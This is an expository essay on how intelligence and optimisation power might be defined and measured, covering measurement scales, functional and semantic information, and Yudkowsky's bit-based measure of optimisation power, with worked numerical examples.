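# Definitions of intelligence and optimisation power as measures of machine capability

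## What must a definition of intelligence do before it can measure a machine?

Intelligence, in everyday use, is the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have tested people for it since 1905, when Alfred Binet gave French schoolchildren thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits. Computer scientists later applied the word to machines that could do some of the same things, but a test made for schoolchildren may not suit a dog, a chess program or a chatbot. This problem has become pressing because many researchers expect machines to become more intelligent than humans, and nobody can check that forecast without knowing what "more intelligent" means.

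Researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence. Some are based on what a system produces, either how well the information in its products fits a purpose or how improbable those products would be without the system. Others are based on the system's average success across many environments, how fast it learns, how well it predicts text, or where it falls on a scale of human abilities. All of them rely on a small set of ideas from measurement theory and computer science.

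### Seventy definitions and no agreement

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) listed 71 definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and joint statements by experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". The psychologist Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as the ability to solve hard problems. Edwin Boring, another psychologist, defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure.

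Legg and Hutter found no standard definition among these, but they found much overlap. Many of the definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with an environment, tie it to success at some goal, and stress adapting to new goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter used these common features to derive their own definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they also expressed as a formula.

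In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, dismissed the list's entries from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He argued that words like "understand" and "reason" only name other human abilities that nobody has explained. That is harsh on a few entries, since rats also have the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", but hardly any of the 53 give a unit or procedure for measuring intelligence.

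Two decades of further work have not produced an agreed definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six leading candidates, from IQ scores to the ability to predict, and reports that none has won wide agreement. Chen then proposes a new definition, which combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) had proposed another months earlier, which includes Legg and Hutter's definition as a special facet.

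Chen has a useful suggestion about how to choose a definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that when scientists replace a loose everyday word with an exact one, it makes no sense to call the replacement true or false, only more or less satisfactory. He judged replacements by their closeness to the everyday word, exactness, fruitfulness in science and, least importantly, simplicity. For example, when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish moved further from everyday usage but became more fruitful. Carnap also noticed that people who disagreed over the definition of "probability" were often defining two different things, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency. People who disagree over the definition of intelligence may also be defining different things.

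### A definition is not yet a measure

A definition fixes what a word means, while a measure is a procedure that yields a number. Physicists define temperature through the motion of molecules, and a nurse measures it with a thermometer. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a finer division from the social sciences. They start with the background concept, which is everything people loosely mean by a word, and narrow it to an explicit definition. They then build an instrument from that definition and use it to produce measurements. For intelligence, the explicit definition might be Legg and Hutter's, the instrument a set of a thousand computer games with a scoring rule, and the measurement a score of 612. Someone who objects to that score may be objecting to the definition or to the choice of games, and Wallach and colleagues want people to argue those two points separately.

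Legg and Hutter (2007) concede in *Universal Intelligence* that nobody can turn their formula for intelligence directly into a test, because it contains a quantity that no computer can calculate. Builders of AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) tend to have the opposite problem, a test without a widely accepted definition of what it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Of these articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of contested notions, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks rest on a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers wanted it to.

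Boring defined intelligence as whatever the tests measure, which rules out any gap between intelligence and test results by definition. The physicist Percy Bridgman took the same view of every scientific quantity. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on this view length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are, strictly speaking, two different quantities. By the same reasoning, every new edition of an IQ test would measure a new kind of intelligence, and nobody could call any edition inaccurate.

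### What the numbers can mean

Once a procedure yields numbers, we need to know which comparisons between them are meaningful. The standard classification comes from the psychologist Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), written after a British committee had been unable to agree in seven years on whether anyone can measure a sensation. Stevens sorted scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information.

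| Scale | Example | Harmless changes | Comparisons that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Anything that keeps the order | Higher or lower |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Also: this gap is bigger than that gap |
| Ratio | Kelvin, kilograms | Multiply by a positive number | Also: twice as much |

The ratio between two temperatures depends on where the scale puts zero. An object at 60 degrees Celsius has twice the reading of one at 30, but the ratio is 1.63 in Fahrenheit (140 to 86) and 1.10 in kelvins (about 333 to 303), which start from a true zero. The Celsius ratio is 2 only because that scale puts zero, by convention, at the freezing point of water.

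"Twice as intelligent" has the same problem. Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assess intelligence on ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones, and that they need not define zero intelligence. Without a zero, "twice" has no meaning. Statisticians have disputed Stevens's classification of scales, and Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who use it to guide statistical software ignore decades of criticism. The point about "twice" does not depend on that dispute, since anyone can check it by changing the units.

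### Bits, goals and short programs

Three more tools come up again and again in definitions of machine intelligence.

A bit is one halving of the possibilities. Picking one card suit from four takes two bits, and picking one item from 1,024 takes ten, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. In general, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. Bits have a true zero (a certain event carries none), so twenty bits is twice as much information as ten, but a twenty-bit event is 1,024 times less likely than a ten-bit one.

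Bits can measure how rare a result is, but someone still has to specify which results are good. A preference ordering only ranks outcomes, such as tea over coffee and coffee over water. A utility function also specifies how much better one outcome is than another, for example by assigning 0 to water, 1 to coffee and 10 to tea. These numbers form an interval scale. If we multiply them by five and add three, they become 3, 8 and 53, but the step from coffee to tea is still nine times the step from water to coffee, so they describe the same preferences.

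The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. It is low for a string of a million zeros, which one line of code can print, and almost always high for a record of a million coin tosses, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and its value depends somewhat on the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity and admit that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

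Rarity and complexity are easy to confuse, but a rare result can be simple to produce. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of writing ten million binary digits so that every digit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so a random string succeeds with probability 2 in 2^10,000,000. Success therefore counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, though a few lines of code can achieve it.

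### What Yudkowsky wanted from a definition

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested treating intelligence as economists treat production, by relating output to inputs. Yudkowsky first set out what he wanted any definition to do, mostly using examples from flight. It should separate function from form, because a perfect copy of a bird will fly but does not help anyone design an aeroplane. It should be quantitative, as lift is, so that engineers can work out how far they are from taking off. It should also not be specific to humans, a mistake he illustrates by imagining the Wright brothers working towards a "Fly-Q" that scores aircraft on the abilities of the average pigeon.

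Yudkowsky also wanted the definition to allow for creative shortcuts. Defining intelligence as skill at chess would exclude shortcuts outside the rules, such as lifting the opponent's queen off the board. He also wanted to compare minds with different goals. The average utility that a system achieves can't be used for this, because one agent's utility of 50 and another's of 10 are on interval scales with unrelated zeros and units. An observer also can't tell what a system's goal is just from the outcome. After any lottery draw, one could claim that the lottery's goal was to produce those six numbers, so Yudkowsky would treat simple goals as far more probable than complicated ones.

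The two best-known tests do badly by these standards. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, and that we call the machine intelligent if the judge cannot tell them apart. Legg and Hutter report the common criticism that this test measures humanness, since a machine has to fake typing errors and hide its speed at arithmetic to pass. They also mention a judge who mistook a real person for a machine because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

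Language models have now passed versions of the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges in a study by Cameron Jones and colleagues took models for human as often as they did actual humans. Jones credits prompts that gave the models human tone, humour and fallibility. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish, judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. So few games cannot rule out that the judges had a modest ability to spot the machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) kept closer to Turing's original rules, and only one participant misidentified the model. That model was GPT-4, which is now old, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Whether or not models pass, the test cannot measure ability above the human level, because a machine can only beat people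 at it by seeming more human than they do.

IQ is at least a number, but testers set it by comparing people with one another, with the average at 100, so it has the same problem as the Fly-Q. Chen points out that a rise from 50 to 55 could be a big advance for a machine and look negligible on the human scale. A machine built from routines for the usual puzzle types can also get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

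Yudkowsky acknowledges that his wishes for a definition do not all fit together. He would also have liked an operational test, but gave it up because it would need a fixed list of tasks, which excludes creative shortcuts, and a fixed way of scoring them, which imposes one goal on every mind. Less obviously, his ban on human parochialism is in tension with his last criterion, that the definition should give high marks to whatever could build nanotechnology and low marks to whatever could not build a wooden wagon. He is checking the definition against the impressive things humans do, much as Carnap asked that a definition stay close to the everyday meaning of the word.

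Another question is whether a definition should account for the resources a system uses. Yudkowsky does not want natural selection to look as intelligent as a human engineer, because it took 3.85 billion years to produce eyes and wings. Legg and Hutter argue against building efficiency into the definition, since a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Yudkowsky concedes that he has no good formula for including resources and may have to accept a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

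### Three senses of "surpass"

A partial ordering may be enough for some forecasts, depending on what the forecaster means by "surpass". Suppose a machine scores 90 at proving theorems, 80 at writing code and 40 at folding laundry, and a person scores 70, 60 and 50.

In the weakest sense, a machine surpasses a person when it does a given task better. The machine has done so twice, and machines have surpassed people in this sense since the first calculators.

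In a much stronger sense, "better" means better at every task. The useful version of this is dominance, which means being at least as good on every task considered and better on some. Here the machine does not dominate the person, because the person is better at laundry. Dominance needs only an ordinal scale for each task, and it doesn't require deciding which tasks matter most. Its weakness is that it depends on which tasks are considered, since a longer list gives the person more chances to be better at one.

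The remaining sense is scoring higher on a single scale. The machine leads by 70 to 60 if the three scores are averaged, but the person leads if laundry gets more than two-thirds of the weight. If the laundry scores are only ordinal, one can also reverse the result by rewriting 40 and 50 as 40 and 110, which loses no information and puts the person ahead on the plain average by 80 to 70. A machine that dominated would not fall behind under any choice of weights or any rewriting that keeps the order.

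Predicting that machines will rank above people on a scale requires only that the scale be ordinal. Predicting that the gap between machines and people will be wider than the gap between two particular people requires an interval scale. Predicting that machines will be a thousand times smarter than us requires a ratio scale, so anyone who predicts this has to explain what zero intelligence means, although Stevens thought psychologists could do without a zero.

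## What does it mean to call order "information that fits a purpose"?

We could judge how intelligent something is by what it produces. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word "order" for what good products have in common, whether they come from a person, a program or natural selection. He defined order as information that fits a purpose. The better the information fits, the more order there is. He developed the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a section on the nature of order.

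### Order, information and complexity

By order, Kurzweil means information that fits a purpose, which is different from both regularity and quantity of information. A string of digits that alternates 010101 is orderly in the everyday sense, but once we have seen the pattern, the rest of the string adds no information. A complete record of the atoms in a rock would take far more bits than the human genome, but nearly all of those bits are random detail that makes no difference to anything we want to know about the rock.

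Complexity is closer to order, but order can rise while complexity stays the same or falls. Kurzweil defined complexity as the smallest amount of meaningful information that characterises a thing, so a rock is simple even though its Kolmogorov complexity would be enormous. He gave the example of a scientific theory that replaces several separate ones, which is simpler and may still fit the observations better. He also cited the human thumb, where a small shift in the pivot point gave our ancestors a more precise grip, which helped them to make tools, but hardly made their bodies more complicated. A better solution may therefore need more information or less, although Kurzweil thought that evolution's trend towards order had generally brought more complexity with it.

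The purpose depends on the case. Kurzweil said that for living things it is survival, and for an evolutionary algorithm it is solving the problem. Such an algorithm is a program that generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies them. If the problem is to design a jet engine, the purpose might be performance, fuel efficiency or some mixture of the two.

Kurzweil conceded that order is harder to measure than complexity, because each situation needs its own measure of success. He left the programmer to supply that measure for an evolutionary algorithm, and suggested economic success as the measure for technology. Order as he defines it therefore has no unit. An engine that burns less fuel than another for the same thrust has more order, but the definition gives no way to work out whether it has twice as much, or whether it has more than a bacterium.

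Kurzweil's definition of intelligence has a similar gap. He called intelligence the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. He admired the designs that natural selection has produced, but rated its intelligence only just above zero because it took so long to produce them. That case is easy to judge because the delay is so extreme. If one program solves 90 problems out of 100 in an hour and another solves 80 in a minute, we can't say which is more intelligent without an exchange rate between problems and minutes, which Kurzweil does not give.

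### Counting the alternatives that work as well

In 2003 the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a quantity that does have a unit, which he called "functional information". He was working on aptamers, short strands of RNA (a chain molecule built from four kinds of nucleotide) that bind tightly to some other molecule. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains his idea, an aptamer has a lot of functional information if it is the only one that can bind to a given target, and less if many others can too.

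*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen et al., 2007) extended this to any system whose parts can combine in many ways. For a given function, a configuration's functional information is −log₂ *F*, where *F* is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at least as well as it does.

For example, a strand of ten nucleotides has 4^10 = 2^20 (1,048,576) possible sequences. Suppose that 16 of them, including ours, bind to the target at least as tightly as ours does. The fraction is 16/2^20 = 2^−16, so our sequence has 16 bits of functional information. If only three others bound at least as tightly, it would have 18 bits. If no others did, it would have 20, the maximum for a strand of ten. The worst sequence has zero bits, because every sequence binds at least as tightly as it does. If no sequence binds at all, functional information for that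 function is undefined.

The formula uses only the ranking of the sequences. Hazen and colleagues note that a chemist may record an enzyme's performance as a reaction rate or as an energy proportional to the logarithm of that rate, and the number of bits is the same either way. Functional information therefore requires only a preference ordering, not a utility function, and still has a true zero. However, the bits measure rarity, not benefit, so the 18-bit sequence may bind a thousand times more tightly than the 16-bit one, or only slightly more.

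Functional information is also consistent with Kurzweil's point that more information need not mean a better fit. Hazen and colleagues imagine ten-letter messages, such as FIREONMAIN, that would bring a fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26^10 possible strings would work, including some with spelling mistakes, which gives about 37 bits of functional information (they print 36). The 22-letter message FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST would bring the brigade whatever letters followed it, so adding a hundred more letters would not make working messages any rarer.

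### From letters to molecules

The fire brigade example depends on a guess because nobody has tested all 141 trillion strings. Computer programs are easier to test in bulk, so Hazen and colleagues used Avida, a simulated world in which short programs act as organisms. They generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions each and counted how often each one performed NAND, a simple logical operation. The number of programs that reached a required count fell smoothly as that count rose, except at a few points, such as between 48 and 49 executions, where it fell abruptly. They suggest that programs can perform NAND repeatedly in several unrelated ways, each with its own maximum count, so a whole family of solutions no longer qualifies once the requirement passes its maximum.

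Because of these steps, the number of bits needed for a small improvement can vary a lot, even within one function. Hazen and colleagues are unsure whether this is true in general or only in Avida. With a sample of ten million, the method also cannot reveal anything much rarer than one in ten million, which is about 23 bits.

The best-known figures for real molecules come from RNA aptamers that bind GTP, a small molecule that cells use as a source of energy and a building block. Experimenters evolve these aptamers in a test tube. They expose a huge pool of random RNA strands to the target, keep the few that stick, copy those with mutations, and repeat. Carothers and colleagues compared 11 different GTP aptamers in 2004. *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP* recounts that each tenfold improvement in binding required a structure about 1,000 times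 rarer among random sequences, which is roughly 10 bits. The weakest and strongest of the 11 differed almost 900-fold in binding strength, so by this rule the strongest should be nearly a billion times rarer. The same pattern held for two RNAs that join other pieces of RNA.

This is a measurement of how much information it takes to fit a purpose better, but it comes from few molecules and few functions. It is also an estimate from samples, since an experiment of this kind may start with 10^14 of the about 10^60 possible sequences of 100 nucleotides. Researchers working with larger systems have to restrict the set of possibilities much further. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) applies functional information to a simulated primitive cell, but it uses only 160 strands because the full set of possible strands was too large to search.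 A choice among 160 strands can show at most 7.3 bits, however rare a working strand may be in the full set.

Even a perfect count would describe only the product. A sequence has the same 16 bits whether a chemist designed it, test-tube evolution found it or a machine copied it. To measure the producer's contribution, we would also have to ask what would have happened without the producer, and that extra step turns this count into optimisation power.

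### A proposed law of increase

Kurzweil believed that evolution builds up order over time. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar law of nature, which states that the functional information of a system will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions.

Wong and colleagues mean this to cover much more than life. Stars begin as mostly hydrogen and helium, and over their lives and violent deaths they produce more than 100 elements. About 20 kinds of mineral condensed around ancient stars, and Earth now has more than 5,900. Nothing in a star or a rock reproduces, so Wong and colleagues use a broad notion of selection, in which stable arrangements of matter outlast unstable ones. They also include selection for processes that keep a system going, such as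 fusion in a star, and selection for the ability to develop new functions.

The law allows functions that are not under selection to decline, and a bacterium may shed genes if a shorter genome copies faster. Wong and colleagues hold that even this loss can increase functional information, as long as the selected function improves. Kurzweil makes a similar point about simpler solutions.

Part of the law follows almost directly from the definition. If selection keeps the configurations that perform better, the survivors perform better than before. Configurations that perform that well are rarer, so their functional information is higher. Two other claims could be tested, namely that selection for function operates in stars and minerals, and that it keeps finding new possibilities. Wong and colleagues suggest looking at Saturn's moon Titan, where they think graphene, a form of carbon, may build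 up on the surface, store hydrogen and so help replenish the methane in the atmosphere. NASA's Dragonfly mission could look for it. Finding graphene would support their chemistry but would not provide a value for functional information, which they acknowledge nobody can yet calculate for most complex evolving systems.

Root-Bernstein objected that the proposal's phrase "selection for" does not match how selection works in biology. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, called this a matter of semantics. They agreed that organisms simply survive and reproduce at different rates, and denied that their law needs any agent driving nature towards a goal. In their title, they add that the law leaves room for simple things to remain common and is not anthropocentric. They are right that selection needs no agent. But to calculate functional information, someone still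 has to specify what the selection is for, and if minerals are selected for durability, a scientist has to call durability a function.

Other scientists have begun to use the idea anyway. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) lists the law among the principles of biology and compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, which governs the growth of disorder. The comparison gives the law too much credit, because physicists can calculate entropy for many systems and have tested the second law on them.

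### Information that keeps a system alive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to continue existing. They use the system's own continued existence as the purpose because they want to avoid having an outsider choose it. If a scientist assigns a goal to a system and counts the information that serves that goal, they point out, the information has meaning for the scientist but not necessarily for the system.

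"Information about its surroundings" here means correlation. If a bird's brain is in one state when its food is under the oak and in another when the food is under the pine, the brain carries information about the food. To find out whether such information matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare what normally happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlation. They imagine moving birds that have hidden food for the winter to random forests. The birds no longer know where any food is, and more of them die within the year. Moving rocks between fields doesn't change how fast they crumble. Moving a hurricane to another patch of warm sea under cool air also makes little difference to its state an hour later, even though a hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant supply of energy.

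To turn this into a number, they use low entropy as the measure of how well a system is managing to exist. Low entropy means the system is likely to be in one of relatively few states. This is true of a living body but not of a decaying one, whose atoms may end up in vastly more arrangements. They then look for the scrambling that destroys the most information without making the system worse off. The information that remains is the semantic information.

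Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an animal knows which one. The animal's state also carries 1,000 bits about other things around it that have no effect on its survival. It then has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings but only one bit of semantic information, the location of the food.

They also simulate an agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, knows which location has the food, and can eat from one step away. Knowing one location out of five takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat without moving if the food is in any of the three central locations, so it only needs to know whether the food is far left, close by or far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so telling them apart takes 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.37 bits. About 60 per cent of the agent's information is therefore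 useful to it.

The benefit of those bits is a separate quantity. In the simulation, scrambling everything the agent knows raises its entropy by 22.1 bits after five time steps, because the agent often starves. The benefit can be negative. A mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it would do better if it sensed nothing.

Semantic and functional information can differ greatly for the same organism. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is a living *E. coli*. If the function is "being a living *E. coli*", that is 46 million bits of functional information. The bacterium's semantic information covers only what it registers about its surroundings, such as the direction in which food is increasing.

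### Who supplies the purpose?

An object's functional information depends on the function chosen, and different functions can rank the same two objects in opposite orders. For example, one RNA sequence might be among the best 16 of 2^20 at binding GTP but only in the better half at cutting another molecule, while a second sequence is the reverse. The first would have 16 bits for binding and 1 for cutting, and the second would have 1 for binding and 16 for cutting. This is a bigger change than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which never changes which of two objects is warmer.

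Avida has the same problem on a small scale. Hazen and colleagues could have scored a program by how often it performed one operation, how many operations it performed in total, or how many different kinds it could perform. They say there is no unique measure and relate all three to strategies that real organisms use. A specialist program would do well on the first score and badly on the third.

Someone who picks the function after seeing the result can get any value of functional information up to the maximum. Every sequence of ten nucleotides, however useless, is the only one that performs the function "being exactly this sequence", so every sequence has 20 bits for some function. Yudkowsky's lottery has the same problem. The measure therefore means something only if people name the function beforehand, or at least choose from a short list of simple ones.

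Hazen's group accepts that the amount of functional information depends on the function. A page on Carnegie Science's *Complexity* research states that complexity "only has meaning in the context of" function. Wong and colleagues argue that this does not make functional information subjective, because scientists can specify the function and the environment objectively. That is true once someone has chosen a function. For example, how tightly an RNA strand binds GTP is a matter of fact, but the facts about the strand do not determine whether we should score it on binding GTP.

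Kolchinsky and Wolpert answer that some systems have a purpose of their own. An organism acts to keep itself going whether or not anyone is studying it. This improves on picking a function from outside, but the scientist still has to make some choices. Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves stress that the scientist chooses the measure of existence. Their measure is entropy, which is low for both a person and a rhinoceros, so, oddly, a person who somehow turned into a rhinoceros need not count as having ceased to exist. The scientist also draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings, sets the starting conditions and picks a period of time, which they suggest could be anything from a tenth of a second to a century for humans.

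They defend the choice of survival on three grounds. First, it applies to every physical system, while most goals apply only to particular situations. Second, survival is almost always necessary for achieving anything else over time. Third, it may one day be possible to derive the right measure from the system's own behaviour, or to choose the boundary and period that give the most semantic information. The second ground is the most persuasive, but it shows only that survival is part of most purposes. A mathematician has to stay alive to prove a theorem, but almost none of her knowledge of topology helps her to stay alive.

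The gap is wider for machines. If we scramble the link between a chess program's memory and the board, it will play terribly, but it will still be on the computer at the end of the game. Over an hour, then, it has almost no semantic information about chess, even if it can beat every human player. Over several years its knowledge of chess might count as semantic information, since people delete programs that play badly, but then its survival depends on what people want from it. Some robots do maintain themselves, though, and for a robot that must find its charger before its battery runs out, the charger's location is semantic information in the full sense.

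Biologists sometimes define a thing's purpose by its history instead. On that view, a small black spot in a frog's field of vision means "fly" because frogs that snapped at such spots ate better and left more descendants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert set this approach aside partly because it applies only to things that have undergone natural selection. One could extend it to AI systems, since training also keeps what works, but the developers decide what counts as working.

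Most machines serve their users' purposes rather than their own. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an artificial pancreas, which measures the sugar in a diabetic person's blood and delivers insulin when it is needed. Its information about blood sugar matters a great deal for the patient's survival, but not for the device's.

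## How is optimisation power counted in bits?

A measure of machine capability has to work with any goal, since an artificial pancreas serves its wearer's purpose and a chess program tries to win whatever happens to the computer afterwards. Yudkowsky proposed optimisation power, which takes a system's goal as given and measures how rarely results as good as the system's would occur without it. He sketched the idea in *Optimization* (2008) and explained it more fully in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He meant it to apply to minds, machines and natural selection.

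### From a ranking to a number

The calculation starts from a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. If the number of outcomes is finite, we can give each one the same weight. We then take the outcome that actually happened, add up the weights of all the outcomes that are at least as good (including that one), and divide by the total weight of all outcomes. Minus the base-two logarithm of this fraction is the optimisation power in bits:

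optimisation power of *x* = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) takes P from a baseline distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser did nothing. Optimisation power then measures how unlikely an outcome at least this good would have been by default. A different baseline can give a very different result, even though the calculation is the same.

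Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a machine brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0. Moving from eighth place to fourth adds one bit, and so does moving from second to first, because each move halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good. If the top two outcomes had a combined baseline probability of 1/16, the second best would score 4 bits.

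*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) quotes a larger example from the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. A solution that would take a million random tries to match or beat has log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9, bits of optimisation. A one-in-a-trillion solution has 39.9 bits. Yudkowsky notes that a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

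A machine's results may vary, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action as its expected score. An action that leads to the best of the eight outcomes (3 bits) 60 per cent of the time and to the second best (2 bits) otherwise has a power of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 bits.

The score depends only on how outcomes are ranked. An investor who values money and one who values the logarithm of money rank all final fortunes in the same order, so they get the same score for the same fortune. They would disagree about gambles, though, and Yudkowsky accepts that scoring a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function. The score would then depend on the share of all possible plans that have at least as high an expected utility. The ranking also has to be consistent. In evolution, one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky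 says we cannot treat a population going round this cycle as optimising anything.

The score does not measure how much better a result is. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter replied that this comes from the problem being solved rather than a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions have a value of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, one bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it means that a system's score alone is not enough to work out how much good or harm the system can do.

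Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is to prevent a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporises the coin, then builds a gigantic structure around the sun to power its search for evidence that the coin survived. The AI has enormous abilities, but it scores only about one bit because the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway.

### The same formula as functional information

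If we replace "performs the function this well" with "is preferred this much" in the definition of functional information, we get Yudkowsky's formula. A chemist who wants strong binding and obtains the RNA sequence with 16 bits of functional information has also achieved 16 bits of optimisation relative to a random draw from all the sequences. The two formulas also agree when some configurations are more likely than others. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* gives every sequence the same probability, but describes the extension to unequal probabilities as straightforward.

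*Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft Matter Systems* (2026) applies the formula to soft materials that respond to their surroundings. It calls the fraction of configurations that work well enough the "random-search probability", which is how Yudkowsky describes his own fraction. According to the paper, nobody has systematically tabulated the values for synthetic polymers.

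The biologists' main contribution is data. Szostak, Hazen and their colleagues chose systems small enough to sample, so they could find out how many bits each improvement requires. Yudkowsky says that exact optimisation powers are out of reach for the vast majority of real problems, and treats the measure as an ideal to approximate. His example of an optimised object is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms, and nobody can count the arrangements of those atoms that would make an equally good car.

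Hazen and colleagues also plotted the number of times a given digit appears in a random string of 100 digits, and this curve has none of the jumps they found in Avida. Coin tosses behave the same way. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, getting at least 50 heads is worth 0.9 bits, at least 60 heads 5.1 bits, and at least 70 heads 14.6 bits. Going from 50 to 60 heads adds about four bits, and going from 60 to 70 adds more than nine. Curves like these let us convert bits back into performance, but only for the system they were measured on.

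Yudkowsky's contribution was to connect the number to whatever produced the result. Optimisation power compares what happened with what would have happened without the optimiser, so it can be evidence that an optimiser was involved.

### Entropy and preferences

Yudkowsky interprets the score as a kind of negative entropy. Entropy, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of the number of equally likely states a system could be in. Eight possible outcomes have 3 bits of entropy. If we learn only that the outcome was one of the best two, 1 bit remains. The difference is 2 bits, which is also the optimisation power of the second-best outcome. In general, optimisation power is the entropy of all the outcomes minus the entropy of those at least as good as the actual one.

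The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Yudkowsky explains how optimisation is still possible by imagining a switch that will save the world if it is set to 1 and destroy it if it is set to 0. We do not know its setting, so we force it to 1. That removes one bit of entropy from the switch, and at least one bit must go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat radiated into space. Total entropy has not fallen, but because we care about the switch and not the photon, the world has become one bit more ordered relative to our preferences.

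Yudkowsky concludes that optimisation would be futile if we cared about the exact state of every photon as much as about the light switch, because the disorder we created would cancel the order. Preferences therefore have to apply to only some features of the world. His account resembles Kurzweil's definition of order in this. The example also shows that bits don't measure importance, since setting a kitchen light to the position one prefers scores one bit too.

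### When it pays to speak of goals

Yudkowsky regards a high score as strong evidence of an optimiser, because such a result would be surprising without one. Audiences sometimes told him that this sounded like the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He replied that the creationists are right about the box but overlook natural selection, which produces rabbits without foresight by keeping the rare useful mutations. A high score is therefore evidence of some optimisation process, which need not be a mind.

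The score depends on knowing what the process prefers, and, as with the lottery draw, anyone can invent a preference afterwards. If 30 coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, a hidden mind that wanted that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky avoids this by borrowing a rule from information theory, which favours the hypothesis that allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting the length of the hypothesis itself. The hidden-mind hypothesis fails because stating which sequence the mind wanted takes the same 30 bits as stating the sequence directly.

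If a system is a real optimiser, describing it as one eventually saves more bits than it uses. Suppose a system keeps producing outcomes in the top 1/1,024 of some simple ranking. Knowing this saves 10 bits each time we describe an outcome, or 100 bits over ten outcomes. If it took 40 bits to specify the ranking and the system's power, the net saving is 60 bits, and we can also predict the next result.

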